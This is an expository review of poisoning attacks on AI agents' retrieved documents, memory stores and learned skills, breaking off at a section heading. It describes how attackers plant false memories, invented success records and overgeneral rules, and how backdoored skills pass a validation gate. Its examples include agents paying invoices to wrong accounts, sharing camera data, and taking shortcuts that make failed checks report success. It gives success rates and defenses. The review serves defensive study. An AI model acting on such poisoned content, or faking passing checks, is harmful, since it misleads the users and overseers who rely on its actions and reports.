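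The limit on how many retrieved texts are poisoned matters a great deal. *PRA-RAG* (2026) samples groups of three texts from the eight that the system retrieves, and combines them in a way designed to resist corruption. In its standard test, one of the eight texts is poisoned, and 35 of the 56 possible groups avoid it. If four were poisoned, only 4 groups would be entirely clean. In the original PoisonedRAG tests, where nearly every retrieved text was planted, there would usually be no clean group. Chen and colleagues make the same point about AgentPoison, which aims to fill every retrieved place with poisoned texts.

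Voting also depends on the genuine documents addressing the question. If four of five retrieved write-ups don't mention how a library behaves and the fifth makes a false claim about it, the false claim wins one vote to none. The attack in Poisoned Playbooks could therefore succeed while staying within the usual limit on the number of poisoned texts.

These systems can also make ordinary answers worse, particularly when a question requires facts from several documents that the system has put into different groups. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, show that the attack success rate can hide such harm. They compared answers to the same questions with and without several existing defenses, and found that a defense could prevent some attacks but also introduce the attacker's answer where it had not appeared before. For example, a defense that fixed 20 answers out of 100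 and corrupted 5 others would lower the success rate by 15 points, a figure that doesn't reveal the 5 new errors.

### Signs of poisoning inside the model

*RevPRAG*, by Tan, Luan and colleagues (2024), examines a language model while it answers. Tan and colleagues recorded the model's activations, the intermediate numbers each layer passes to the next, at the end of the input, just before the answer began. They then trained a small neural network to distinguish activations that preceded correct answers from those that preceded the attacker's answers. To classify a new answer, the system finds the most similar of 100 labelled examples and copies its label.

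Unlike voting, this method doesn't rely on most of the retrieved texts being genuine. Tan and colleagues tested it with one to five planted texts among the five retrieved. The ranges below cover three language models.

| Planted texts out of five | Poisoned answers detected | Correct answers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.0–98.9% | 2.2–4.9% |
| 3 | 96.3–99.5% | 0.4–4.3% |
| 5 | 97.2–98.5% | 1.6–6.1% |

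RevPRAG doesn't change the model's answers, so it reduces ordinary accuracy only through false alarms. If a system answers 80% of questions correctly and withholds every flagged answer, a false-alarm rate of 4.9% would reduce its correct answers to about 76%. The paper describes the false-alarm rate as close to 1%, but it reached 7.5% with one combination of model and retriever. RevPRAG also doesn't supply a correct answer to replace a poisoned one.

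Like Microsoft's backdoor scanner, RevPRAG needs access to the model itself, so customers of a commercial model would have to rely on the provider to run it. The tests used models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters. They compared the attacker's answers only with correct ones, so it is unclear how often RevPRAG would mistake an ordinary error for poisoning.

It is also unclear whether RevPRAG would detect a false claim about a new vulnerability. Most of the test questions were about facts that the models' training data may have covered. If the activations partly reflect a conflict between the text and what the model learned in training, the signal could be much weaker on a subject missing from that training. *Cordon-MAS* (2026) raises the further concern that such detectors are fragile when attackers optimize their texts to evade them.

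Park and colleagues recommend limiting what the agent may do when its plan depends mainly on a claim it cannot verify. The agent should then look for more evidence or refer the decision to a person. This could prevent harm even when every detector has missed the false document, but it would slow the agent down on new vulnerabilities, because many honest claims about them are equally hard to verify.

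## False memories written during ordinary use

An agent bases its memory records on what people tell it and what it reads. Anyone who can send it a message, or leave a file where it will look, therefore has some influence over its memory store, even though only the agent can write to it. That restriction makes the store look safer than a knowledge base that collects public pages. d’Oleire Uquillas, in *When Your AI Assistant Gets Gaslit*, illustrates a Princeton University study of this kind of influence with an assistant that buys its owner a yacht because of something someone once said on Discord, a chat service.

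AgentPoison's attacker had to place records in the store directly. The attackers in this section get the agent to do it for them.

### Poisoning through conversation

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced MINJA, an attack that uses only the ordinary chat interface. It is designed for agents that keep one memory store for all their users and imitate the most similar past records when they receive a new request.

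In one version, the attacker wants a medical agent to answer questions about one patient with another patient's data, which could lead to the wrong prescription. The attacker asks normal questions about the first patient and adds a false statement that leads the agent to look up the second. The agent saves each question together with its own reasoning. The attacker then repeats the questions with less and less of the added text. The agent keeps making the substitution because it retrieves its earlier records as examples. By the end, the store contains ordinary questions paired with false reasoning that the agent wrote itself.

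Dong and colleagues tested a shopping agent, a health-records agent with two databases, and a question-answering agent. For each target, they randomly mixed 10 or 15 attack questions with 30 or 50 ordinary ones from other users. On average, 98.2% of the attack questions produced the false reasoning, and the agents later repeated it when answering 76.8% of new questions about the target. The average repetition rate ranged from 57.0% for patient numbers to 98.9% for one version of the shopping agent.

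Average performance on unrelated questions changed by less than 2 percentage points in the health and shopping tests, so a benchmark that never mentioned the target would have missed the attack. Average performance fell by 10 points in the question-answering tests, possibly because the poisoned records left less room for genuine examples.

The 98.2% insertion rate is weak evidence of how well a quality check would work, because these agents had almost no checks. The health and question-answering agents saved every completed task. The shopping agent saved only tasks that satisfied the user, but the user who asks an attack question is the attacker, so attackers would be judging their own records.

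The attacker also supplied a large share of the records in each store. The health agent began with only four records, so after 15 attack questions and 50 ordinary ones, at least a fifth of its records came from the attacker. When Dong and colleagues raised the number of ordinary questions from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% for patient numbers but stayed above 80% for medications and shopping. None of the ordinary questions concerned the target, so the agent had no genuine records about the same patient or product to retrieve instead of the false ones. A busy hospital's store would probably contain such records.

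If each user had a separate store, the attacker's questions would poison only the attacker's own. Dong and colleagues reply that an attacker could take over the victim's account, but someone who has done that can do a lot of harm without MINJA. Shared memory is a more realistic assumption for teams. *MemPoison* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Anthropic's Claude Tag, a workplace agent that serves everyone in a Slack channel and accumulates context for the whole channel. An attacker would still have to belong to the channel or control a member's account.

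### Screening the questions

Dong and colleagues had GPT-4o review each question before it reached the agent. They gave GPT-4o either a specific instruction that described the attack on the health agent or a general instruction to flag anything risky.

| Agent and target | Attack questions flagged (specific) | Attack questions flagged (general) | Ordinary questions wrongly flagged (general) |
|---|---|---|---|
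| Health records, patient numbers | 97.0% | 91.1% | 68% |
| Health records, medications | 96.3% | 89.6% | 6% |
| Shopping | 0% | 39.3% | 0% |
| Question answering | 0% | 32.2% | 4% |

They conclude that a precise instruction doesn't transfer to other agents and a general one can raise too many false alarms. They also find that the embeddings of false and genuine records overlap too much for a simple similarity filter to separate them.

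Screening may be more useful than these results suggest, because the attack requires many questions. If the reviewer had an independent 39.3% chance of flagging each of 15 shopping questions, it would miss all of them about 0.06% of the time (0.607¹⁵), so an operator who suspended an account at the first flag would nearly always stop the attack. In practice, the questions resemble each other, so a reviewer that misses one is more likely to miss the rest. An attacker could also spread the questions over several accounts.

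*MemIncept*, a later attack, is based on the observation that more effective injections tend to be easier to detect. It tries to avoid this trade-off by using a set of harmless-looking queries that influence the agent only in combination.

### Invented records of success

In *MemoryGraft*, Srivastava and He (2025) delivered the attack through documentation rather than conversation. They targeted DataInterpreter, a data-analysis agent from the MetaGPT framework, running on GPT-4o. The agent saves records of successful tasks and uses them as examples for later ones. The attacker supplies an ordinary-looking file, such as a software project's README. After the agent processes the file, its store contains records of successful tasks that never happened.

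The store in the experiment held 100 clean records and 10 poisoned ones. The poisoned records contained recommendations for unsafe shortcuts and had labels such as "validated" and "safe". The shortcuts included skipping a check on the data's format, filling in missing values with zeros and reporting success, running a script from an outside server, and sending data to an outside address to save time.

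The agent searches its store in two ways and combines the results:

retrieved records = top 3 by shared words ∪ top 3 by embedding similarity

A poisoned record therefore needs to rank highly in only one of the two searches. Srivastava and He asked 12 questions about common tasks such as cleaning data and preparing reports. The searches returned 48 records in total, and 23 of them (47.9%) were poisoned. Choosing 48 records at random would have returned about four poisoned ones.

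This is the only effect that Srivastava and He measured. They write that the agent adopted the unsafe shortcuts, but they don't report how many tasks it completed that way. They infer adoption from the agent's tendency to imitate what it retrieves. They also infer that the effect lasts across sessions, because the poisoned store remains on disk until someone deletes it.

The 47.9% figure depends heavily on the setup. The file contained code that built the whole store, so the attacker supplied the 100 clean records as well as the 10 poisoned ones. Records from a team's own past work might compete much more strongly with the poisoned ones. Srivastava and He also wrote the poisoned records and the test questions, and the two covered many of the same subjects.

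A more serious limitation is that the attack works only if the agent runs code it finds in documentation. An attacker who can make an agent run code may be able to steal its files immediately, as the ClawHavoc skills did. MemoryGraft is therefore weak evidence that an agent will save false successes just from reading about them.

If an agent did imitate these records, checks based on task success could make the problem worse. Several of the shortcuts make a failed check report a pass, so an agent that used one would appear to have completed its task and would save the result as another success.

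### Nine weaknesses and six kinds of attack

In a paper presented at a 2026 ICML workshop, Dash and colleagues tested attacks that only require the agent to read something. They identified nine weaknesses that expose the four ways of writing a memory to attack: on instruction, under a standing policy, in a summary or as a new procedure.

- Two are in the model, which can't reliably distinguish instructions from data or remember which source a statement came from.
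- Two are in the developer's prompts. The policy on what to save is vague, and the instructions for summarizing don't separate trusted sources from untrusted ones.
- Five are in the system's design. Nothing checks a memory before storage, and material from every source shares one input. Outside content can bring on a summary by filling up the input. Nothing inspects a new skill, and an agent that refines its own skills may build further steps around a bad one.

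The MPBench benchmark has 3,240 test cases in six classes. In each case, the researchers put false content in something the agent processes, such as a file or an email. They check the memory store after the session, then start a new session with a related request and see whether the agent acts on the false memory. They tested two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both running on the model GPT-OSS-120B.

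OpenClaw stored the false content in 34.25% of cases on average and later acted on 17.40% of what it had stored. The figures for HERMES were 66.67% and 64.70%. The table shows the product of the two rates for each class, which is an estimate of how often an attempt succeeded from start to finish.

| Kind of attack | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: stored and acted on | HERMES: stored | HERMES: stored and acted on |
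|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command to remember something | 18.3% | 8.1% | 42.7% | 36.8% |
| Command that takes effect when the user gives a routine "yes" | 67.9% | 9.4% | 76.0% | 70.5% |
| Repetition, so that a summary retains the claim | 45.1% | 5.1% | 85.2% | 59.5% |
| Plausible false fact | 8.3% | 0.5% | 64.5% | 27.2% |
| False record of a past success | 31.7% | 3.7% | 73.3% | 26.0% |
| Harmful step in a new skill | not applicable | not applicable | 58.3% | 36.0% |
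| Average | 34.3% | 5.3% | 66.7% | 42.7% |

False records of success are the closest equivalent to MemoryGraft, and here the researchers observed that HERMES later acted on 35.45% of the false successes it had stored, and OpenClaw on 11.72%. Agents sometimes imitate invented experience, but retrieving a record doesn't guarantee that they will.

HERMES was more vulnerable partly because it saves more readily, summarizes its memory at only 2,200 characters and loads that memory into every session. Dash and colleagues note that saving and retrieving freely also helps an agent with long tasks, so restricting memory sacrifices some of that benefit.

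These rates come from a single model and apply to follow-up requests related to the false memory. The researchers placed email, Slack and web page content directly in the agent's input and labeled it as untrusted, whereas a deployed agent would fetch it with a tool. The label could have made the agents more cautious than usual.

### From storage to harm

In *MemSecBench*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) traced false memories to a recorded consequence, such as a message that a simulated outside service accepted. In one case, a supplier's document gives payment details and says they are valid only until June 30. The agent saves the details without the date, and on July 13 it pays an invoice to the obsolete account. A reviewer who looked only at the stored record could not tell that the details had an expiry date.

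The benchmark has 310 cases from coding, office work and daily life. The researchers ran each one in 24 configurations, which combined two agents (OpenClaw and HERMES), four memory systems and three language models. These are the average results:

| Stage reached | Share of all cases |
|---|---|
| The agent writes something to memory | 91.1% |
| The false content persists there | 84.2% |
| The agent recalls it in a later task | 76.1% |
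| The agent adopts it in its decisions | 53.7% |
| The intended consequence occurs | 50.3% |

Attacks failed most often at adoption, where agents ignored or rejected about 29% of the false memories they had recalled. Once an agent adopted a false memory, harm nearly always followed. Counting every stored false memory as a successful attack would have given a success rate of 84% instead of 50%.

The 50.3% average is far higher than the roughly 5% that MPBench implies for OpenClaw. With its own memory files, OpenClaw completed 41% to 59% of the attacks in MemSecBench, depending on the model. In MPBench the attacker can't speak to the agent as its user, whereas some MemSecBench attacks are direct instructions. In one case, the attacker tells a smart-home agent to always share device and camera information with an after-sales group. The later task asks the agent to search its memory, which makes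 recall more likely. MemSecBench doesn't model how an attacker gets this access, so its rates apply only once the attacker has it.

No memory system was consistently safest. Mem0, which extracts facts from conversations, reduced the rate of completed attacks by 4.2 to 13.5 percentage points when it replaced OpenClaw's own memory. In HERMES with the model MiniMax-M3, switching to Mem0 raised the rate from 34.8% to 48.7%. A buyer can't rely on a memory system's security rating unless the test used the same agent and model.

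The researchers ran each combination of case and configuration only once, so small differences between configurations may be due to chance. A language model judged most of the stages. It agreed with each of two human reviewers on about 91% of 500 sampled records, which leaves enough error to make small differences even less reliable.

### Repair

MemSecBench also tested whether an agent could repair its memory when given a neutral request that didn't identify the false content. The agent removed or neutralized the false memory in 86.3% of poisoned cases, but it also kept every genuine memory it was supposed to preserve in only 56.1%. In another 30.2%, it dealt with the false memory but failed to preserve at least one genuine one.

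A removal rate means little unless the tester also counts what the agent lost, because deleting everything would remove any false memory. With the memory system A-MEM and the model GPT-5.5, OpenClaw repaired 93.3% of poisoned stores without losing required memories, while HERMES repaired 24.0%.

### Five memory systems compared

MINJA and MemoryGraft both assume that a store keeps what enters it largely intact. Wang and colleagues object that real memory systems select and rewrite information before storing it, which could discard or alter the false content. They report an attack that survives this process, with success rates of up to 95%.

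Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) test the objection more broadly in *MemoryDojo*. They gave an agent long sequences of tasks in separate sessions and added false instructions to one tool result in the first session. The agent then continued its ordinary work without further interference. The benchmark contains 155 sequences, and the table covers the 93 whose tasks all came from one domain, such as banking or travel. The agent ran on GPT-5.6-Luna.

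| Memory system | What it stores | Runs that stored the false content | Later tasks that retrieved it | Retrievals that led to the attacker's action | Runs with at least one such action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Linked notes | 98.9% | 89.8% | 23.4% | 45.7% |
| Graphiti | A graph of facts | 98.4% | 33.4% | 23.2% | 24.7% |
| Letta | Several levels of memory | 98.9% | 64.9% | 23.6% | 16.7% |
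| Mem0 | Extracted facts | 60.8% | 56.7% | 13.9% | 14.5% |
| Memora | Linked facts and episodes | 97.9% | 86.2% | 23.7% | 38.7% |

Rewriting led Mem0 to discard the false content in about 39% of runs, but the other four systems almost always kept at least part of it. Selection before storage therefore blocked much less false content than Wang and colleagues' objection implies. A single exposure was enough to plant the content, whereas MINJA needed repeated questions.

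Retrieval can keep a stored false memory from reaching the agent. In one banking run, Graphiti stored the false instruction exactly, but its search returned only short statements of fact that left the instruction out. An inspector would have found the poison in the store, even though the agent didn't receive it in that search.

In four of the systems, about a quarter of retrievals led to the action the attacker wanted. A longer sequence gives an agent more chances to take that action, so the share of affected runs can be high even if most retrievals do no harm. When the researchers used a language model to tailor the false content to each memory system, the share of later tasks affected rose by about 2 to 31 percentage points. Letta had the largest increase, although it retrieved the content only slightly more often than before. Most of the change came from the content being more persuasive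 once retrieved.

False memories can also multiply. An agent that acts on one may save a record of what it did, and that record becomes another example. Across the five systems, 18% to 40% of sessions that retrieved false content retrieved at least one of these later copies. Deleting the original record would leave the copies in place.

Most of these tests began with an empty store, which favors the attacker. Yang and colleagues therefore ran 31 mixed-domain sequences after giving the agent a history of about 48 harmless sessions, with roughly 500 messages. In every system, the false content affected fewer later tasks than in the same kind of sequence without a history. Letta's retrieval rate fell from 55.7% to 7.9%, and the attack never succeeded there. In the other four systems, the false content affected between 1.5% and 5.3% of later tasks. Dong and colleagues saw a similar decline for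 patient numbers as genuine records accumulated. But in Memora, where the rate was 5.3%, 45.2% of runs still included at least one harmful action, so even a low rate per task is a concern for someone who uses an agent every day.

### Delayed effects

In what *Hidden in Memory* calls sleeper memory poisoning, a document or web page causes an assistant to save a false claim about its user. The claim can stay dormant until a relevant request arrives, and it can then affect several later conversations.

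Suppose the relevant request comes up in one session out of 50. A tester who watches the agent for ten sessions after it saves the false memory has about an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰) of seeing nothing wrong. If the attack also needs a secret trigger, the tester could watch for years without seeing it work.

Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories* describes a University of Calgary study of such delays, in the words of one of the researchers. The study covered 2,614 simulated multi-step attacks of four types: chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift. The researchers followed the agent's behavior over time instead of recording only whether each attack succeeded. Slow-drift and backdoor attacks could escape evaluations that looked at one step at a time, and became apparent only in later interactions. The article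 gives no detection rates, so it doesn't show how often this happened or how much better a longer evaluation would do.

Checking each change separately can miss slow drift. Suppose an agent has a stored rule that it may approve expenses of up to $100 without asking, and an attacker gets it to raise the limit by 5% on 20 occasions. A check that flags any single change above 10% would miss every increase, but the limit would end at about $265. Comparing the current rule with the original would reveal the change, if someone had kept the original.

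Harm can also come from a combination of records. Gao and colleagues (2026), in a different paper called *MemPoison*, found that checks run when a record is saved admit records that look harmless but become harmful later, when the agent retrieves them together or a trigger appears. For example, one record might state that a supplier has changed banks, and another that its invoices no longer need confirmation. A reviewer might reasonably accept both, since either could be true. An agent that retrieves them together could then pay an invoice into a stranger's account without checking with anyone.

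### Attacks outside simulations

All of these success rates come from tests in which agents worked with simulated services or experimental task sets, and in most cases the researchers chose a later request that would bring up the false memory. A real attacker has to guess what the user will ask, but can poison thousands of agents at once and needs only a few of them to receive the right request. If an attack succeeded in 1% of attempts, a web page that 10,000 agents read would compromise about 100 of them.

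Simulations also leave out the people who use the agent. Someone who notices a payment to the wrong account may correct the memory before it does more damage, whereas the simulated sequences in MemoryDojo continued without correction. A user is much less likely to notice that an agent has skipped a validation check, because the finished report looks the same.

Dash and colleagues list real-world incidents involving Google's Gemini, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Bedrock. Yang and colleagues cite a February 2026 report by Microsoft's security researchers on manipulating AI memory for profit, so the technique has attracted some commercial interest. Attacks may be more common than the known cases suggest, because false memories can lie dormant and may resemble honest mistakes.

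## True successes that teach a harmful rule

Every record in the SkillPoison attack describes a real task with a correct, verified result. The attacker does harm by choosing which successes the agent learns from. Checking whether the agent completed each task therefore doesn't help, though a system could have used that check to reject MemoryGraft's records, which described successes that never happened.

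### From a local success to a general rule

Suppose a company's agent writes financial reports and forms skills from its past work. The board wants its summaries rounded to whole thousands of dollars, but invoices must give exact amounts. An attacker picks 15 successful board summaries and attaches a short note to each, truthfully stating that the summary passed its check because the agent rounded the figures and would have failed otherwise. The attacker leaves out that the requirement applies only to the board. The agent forms a skill that rounds amounts in every financial report, and later bills a customer $12,000 instead of $12,480.

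Zhang and colleagues define the attacker's aim by two conditions on the finished skill ŝ:

p\* ∈ Beh(ŝ) and Γ̂(p\*) ⊈ Γ\*

Here p\* is the target behavior and Beh(ŝ) is the set of behaviors in the skill, so the first condition means that the skill keeps the behavior. Γ\* is the set of contexts in which the behavior is right, and Γ̂(p\*) is the set of contexts in which the skill leads the agent to apply it. The second condition means that the agent applies the behavior in at least one context where it is wrong. In the example, Γ\* contains only board summaries, while Γ̂(p\*) contains all financial reports.

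The attacker first looks for successes in which the target behavior occurred naturally and affected the result. They then attach notes explaining what in the task called for the behavior, how it contributed to the success and what would have gone wrong without it. Finally, they spread the chosen records across several categories of task. The behavior is then one of the few things the records have in common, so the system that forms the skill is likely to treat it as a general lesson.

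### Earlier attacks on skill formation

Three earlier attacks also worked through the records an agent learns from, but those records contained something that a careful reader could object to.

In *SkillJack*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) disguised harmful actions as useful functions, for example by calling the transfer of data to an outside address a backup. A language model judge flagged 98.5% of the raw records, but only 11.4% of the skills that a system called SkillX extracted from them. This comparison may exaggerate the drop, because SkillX turned 65 records into 264 skills. If only one skill per record contained the harmful step, even a perfect judge would have flagged only about 25%. A second system, Anything2Skill, produced about one skill per usable record, and the judge's detection rate fell from 100% to 44.4%.

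Deleting the original records was often too late to stop an attack. In a test with matched tasks, 80% of the attacks that worked through a skill still worked after the deletion. Ying and colleagues inferred this from which skills the system selected and did not carry out the harmful actions.

*When Experience Becomes Instruction* describes PoisonedEvolution, an attack in which Chen and colleagues rewrote records of completed spreadsheet tasks so that a harmful step seemed to remove an obstacle and lead to success. When 3 of 30 records contained the step, the system SkillClaw wrote it into a skill in 91.0% of 600 trials. The system presented in *Trace2Skill* (2026) did so in 61.5% of another 600 trials, which used records of failed tasks that suggested the missing step had caused the failure. All these trials ended once the system had written the skill, so they don't measure whether an agent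 would act on it.

Repeating the step across more records made the attack more reliable. In a smaller test on SkillClaw, one altered record out of 30 was enough in 5 of 25 trials, two were enough in 21 trials, and three were enough in all 25. Altered records were less effective when they mentioned the step without connecting it to the outcome, working in only 8 of 25 trials.

*OEP* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest forerunner of SkillPoison, an attack that combines solutions to unusual problems with warnings of disaster. In one example, the attacker describes two trips that ended in a hurricane and a blizzard because nobody had checked the forecast. The agent adopts the rule of checking the weather before any booking, and later wastes a step doing so for an indoor business meeting. On math problems, the attack succeeded 14.57% of the time with correct solutions alone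 and 59.14% with the warnings added.

The disasters are invented, however, and the solutions are not always correct. In one published medical case, the attacker's solution is a wrong diagnosis, which the warning then corrects. When a language model checked the material for false or harmful content, the success rate on math problems fell to 40.29%.

Zhang and colleagues first ran a small test of SkillJack and PoisonedEvolution on two skill-formation systems, Trace2Skill and AutoSkill. They made nine attempts with each combination, 36 in total. The systems rejected 24 attempts and kept only part of the target behavior in nine. The other three, all with SkillJack on Trace2Skill, each produced a skill with the complete behavior.

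This is weak evidence that the earlier attacks generally fail. PoisonedEvolution failed in all nine attempts on Trace2Skill, but Chen and colleagues measured a 61.5% success rate there. If that were the true rate, nine straight failures would have a probability of about 0.02%, so the two tests must have differed in some important way, perhaps in the target behavior or the language model. In one setting of Zhang and colleagues' own main experiment, PoisonedEvolution succeeded 93.55% of the time on the same system.

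### The SkillPoison experiment

The main experiment used three public benchmarks, with one target behavior for each:

- **HANS** asks whether one sentence follows from another. The target behavior is to answer yes when the second sentence is a fragment of the first. This often works, but "the lawyer beside the judge laughed" doesn't imply that the judge laughed.
- **PAWS** asks whether two sentences mean the same thing. The target behavior is to answer yes when they contain the same content words. That is right for two versions of a sentence that differ only in how they write a date, but wrong for a flight from Rome to Oslo and one from Oslo to Rome.
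- **DS1000** asks for short programs. The target behavior is to renumber the rows of a table before returning it, which is wrong when the task needs the original row labels.

Each system formed its skill from 15 records, and the agent ran on DeepSeek V4-Flash. Zhang and colleagues counted an attack as successful on a question only if the agent answered correctly without the attack, answered incorrectly with the poisoned skill, and showed signs of the target behavior. For HANS and PAWS, the last condition depended partly on the model's report that a skill influenced its answer. For DS1000, the program had to contain the renumbering step, run, and give the wrong output.

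| Benchmark | Skill-formation system | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy with attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | AutoSkill | 94.00% | 24.00% | 73.68% |
| HANS | Trace2Skill | 92.00% | 13.00% | 71.05% |
| PAWS | AutoSkill | 80.00% | 57.62% | 17.86% |
| PAWS | Trace2Skill | 78.57% | 3.81% | 95.71% |
| DS1000 | AutoSkill | 53.57% | 44.05% | 30.56% |
| DS1000 | Trace2Skill | 53.57% | 35.95% | 36.64% |

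The abstract gives only the 95.71% figure, which is the highest of the six and far from typical. It is only about two percentage points above PoisonedEvolution's result in the same setting. With GPT-5.5 instead of DeepSeek in that setting, SkillPoison succeeded 17.24% of the time, and its best result with GPT-5.5 in any setting was 52.30%.

Part of the gap between the two systems on PAWS may come from how they load skills. Trace2Skill places the skill in the model's input for every task, while AutoSkill retrieves it only when it seems relevant. The poisoned skill influenced 99.52% of the PAWS answers with Trace2Skill and 44.29% with AutoSkill.

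Some of the success rates should be treated with caution because at least one is impossible under the stated definition, which counts only questions the agent answered correctly without the attack. With Qwen V3.8 Flash, AutoSkill and HANS, the agent's accuracy fell from 85% without the attack to 37% with it, so 63% of its answers were wrong. The reported success rate of 84% would require about 71% of all answers to be wrong (0.84 × 85%). The accuracy figures don't depend on the success rate and still show large losses on HANS.

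According to the abstract, all the supplied records were correct and passed both verification and an inspection of their wording. The attack's task selection supports the claim about correctness because it filters out records that don't meet the task's requirements. But the paper reports no experiment on inspecting the wording and tests no defense.

### The effect of the notes

The attacker in SkillPoison may choose which records the system learns from and attach notes to them, but can't alter what the agent did, whether it succeeded or how the system forms skills. The notes turned out to be essential in two of the three benchmarks. These are the accuracy results with AutoSkill:

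| Condition | HANS | PAWS | DS1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 94.00% | 80.00% | 53.57% |
| Full attack | 24.00% | 57.62% | 44.05% |
| Attack without the notes | 96.00% | 90.48% | 45.24% |
| Attack without the spread across categories | 96.00% | 88.57% | 47.61% |

Without the notes, biased selection of records did no measurable damage on HANS or PAWS, but most of the accuracy loss on DS1000 remained.

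The note about what would have gone wrong was especially influential. Removing only this note cut the success rate on HANS from 73.68% to 1.03% with AutoSkill, and from 71.05% to 34.02% with Trace2Skill. Similarly, in *OEP*, a correct solution had little effect until the attacker added a warning. In both attacks, the agent seems to learn the rule mainly from a claim about consequences.

A system could therefore ignore contributors' explanations and form its skill from the task, the actions and the result. The ablation comes closest to testing this defense, and its results are encouraging for HANS and PAWS. However, an attacker who expected the system to discard the explanations might choose different records, and the experiment didn't test that case.

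### Where an attacker could have this access

The threat model best fits someone who sells or donates a prepared collection of records. In a market for agent memory, a seller could offer verified successes with helpful commentary, and a certifier could truthfully confirm that each success happened.

This attack less clearly applies to a shared pool such as SkillClaw's, which gathers sessions from many users. Users decide which tasks to give their agents, but they may not be able to choose which sessions the system learns from or attach notes. If an agent learns only from its owner's work, an outsider would need another way to influence which sessions it learns from.

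The attacker also needs a behavior that is right in some tasks and wrong in others. The attack is therefore more likely to cause mistaken answers than stolen passwords, although a mistake in an invoice or a prescription can still be serious.

In Zhang and colleagues' test, the attacker supplied all 15 records, but a real contributor would usually have to compete with other contributors. The attack was weaker with fewer records. With five, its success rate on Trace2Skill fell to between 13.80% and 34.00%, depending on the benchmark.

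Wang and colleagues model the effect of mixing chosen and ordinary cases. If a share α of the records comes from the attacker, the apparent success rate of a behavior is

α × (success rate in the chosen cases) + (1 − α) × (success rate in ordinary cases)

Suppose rounding is right in all of the attacker's records and in 10% of ordinary ones. Rounding appears to work 100% of the time if the attacker supplies all the records, but only 19% of the time if the attacker supplies 3 out of 30. Mixing in ordinary cases similarly weakened the attack in Wang and colleagues' tests.

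This protection works only if the ordinary records contain evidence against the rule. Records of travel bookings, for example, would do little to correct a false rule about invoices. PoisonedEvolution succeeded with 3 records out of 30, probably in part because the other 27 were unrelated to the harmful step.

### Why each record passes inspection

The attacker's board summaries are genuine, so an honest employee could have submitted the same ones. A check that examines one record at a time can't reject the attacker's summaries without also rejecting the employee's, and the agent would then lose valid experience. The collection is misleading because it contains no invoices, which the check can't detect from any single record.

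Comparing the whole collection with a wider set of records could reveal the bias. Suppose 30% of the company's successful reports involve rounding. If someone picked 15 of them at random, the probability that all 15 involved rounding would be 0.3¹⁵, or about one in 70 million. The test requires a representative set of the company's own reports and a reason to count rounding rather than some other feature. The result also wouldn't establish bad intent, since an honest accountant who writes only for the board would submit a similar collection, but the agent could learn the wrong rule either way.

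Chen and colleagues tried a different check on the collection, based on who supports a proposed rule. The check requires evidence from at least three users, rejects a rule if most of its evidence comes from one source, and penalizes records with very similar wording. In a pilot test, it blocked all 25 poisoned skills whose evidence came from a single group and accepted the one honest example tested. It might stop a lone seller, but an attacker with several accounts could imitate independent support. Chen and colleagues call the result preliminary, and Zhang and colleagues didn't test SkillPoison against this check.

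### Testing the skill on other tasks

The finished skill is easier to test than the records because an overgeneral rule has no secret trigger and causes errors in ordinary work. But the test must include tasks unlike those the skill was learned from. *Trace2Skill* defines a successful skill as one that raises the agent's pass rate on a test set separate from those tasks. That test set could consist entirely of new board summaries, and the rounding skill would do well on it.

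The choice of test pairs can greatly change a skill's score on HANS. Zhang and colleagues tested only pairs in which the second sentence doesn't follow from the first, where the target rule gives the wrong answer, and AutoSkill's accuracy was 24%. In the full benchmark, the second sentence does follow in half of the pairs. If the agent answered all of those correctly, the same skill would score 62% on a balanced test and 100% on a test of only those pairs.

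A tester should run each task with and without the skill, since an agent may fail for other reasons. On DS1000, the agent failed almost half the tasks even without an attack. The test should also load skills the way the system normally does, because a rule for board summaries does no harm to an invoice if the agent never loads it for that task. Paired testing across unrelated tasks is a reasonable proposal, but nobody in these studies has tried it as a defense against SkillPoison.

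Wang and colleagues tested two ways of questioning a rule before the agent adopts it. Having the agent search for a broader range of cases reduced the success rate of their attack on math problems from 59.14% to 37.43%, and having several agents debate the rule reduced it to 28.86%. Debate might work less well against SkillPoison, because true records and accurate notes give the other agents less to dispute.

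Zhang and colleagues conclude that skill formation needs to preserve the conditions under which a behavior is valid, but they don't build or test a way to do this. One untested option is to require every new rule to include a case where it should not apply. An agent that had to find such a case for the rounding rule would have a reason to look at the invoices.

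## A backdoored skill that passes its validation test

Testing a skill on tasks outside the training set could expose an overgeneral rule like the one about rounding. SkillOpt's validation gate runs such a test automatically. In *When Feedback Becomes a Backdoor*, Koh, Lee and colleagues produced backdoored skills that passed this test by changing only some of the training tasks and their reference answers.

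### How SkillOpt edits a skill

Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *SkillOpt*, train the skill and leave the model that uses it unchanged. A second model, the optimizer, edits the text. With the default settings, each round has six steps:

1. The agent attempts 40 training tasks with the current skill.
2. A scoring program compares the results with reference answers.
3. The optimizer reflects on failures and successes separately, in groups of eight, and proposes passages to add, delete or replace.
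4. It merges the proposals, gives priority to those that correct failures, and filters out duplicates and points specific to one example.
5. If too many proposals remain, it ranks them by expected usefulness and keeps the best. The limit, called the edit budget, starts at four and falls to two.
6. The agent attempts a separate set of validation tasks with the edited skill. The new version replaces the old one only if it scores strictly higher, so a tie counts as a rejection.

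After each full pass through the training data, the optimizer also writes longer-term lessons into a protected section that ordinary edits can't change. These lessons have to pass the validation gate too.

Yang and colleagues report that SkillOpt raised GPT-5.5's average score on six benchmarks from 58.8% to 82.3%. In *Skill Issue*, an independent evaluation, Kozyrev, Kozyrev and Podkopaev (2026) used SkillOpt to write skills for three code repositories and measured an average gain of only 0.1 percentage points over an empty skill. They had only 20 to 26 test tasks per repository, too few to distinguish a small gain from the agent's ordinary variation between runs. A validation gate that compares two versions of a skill on a small set of tasks has the same problem.

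### Wrong answers as feedback

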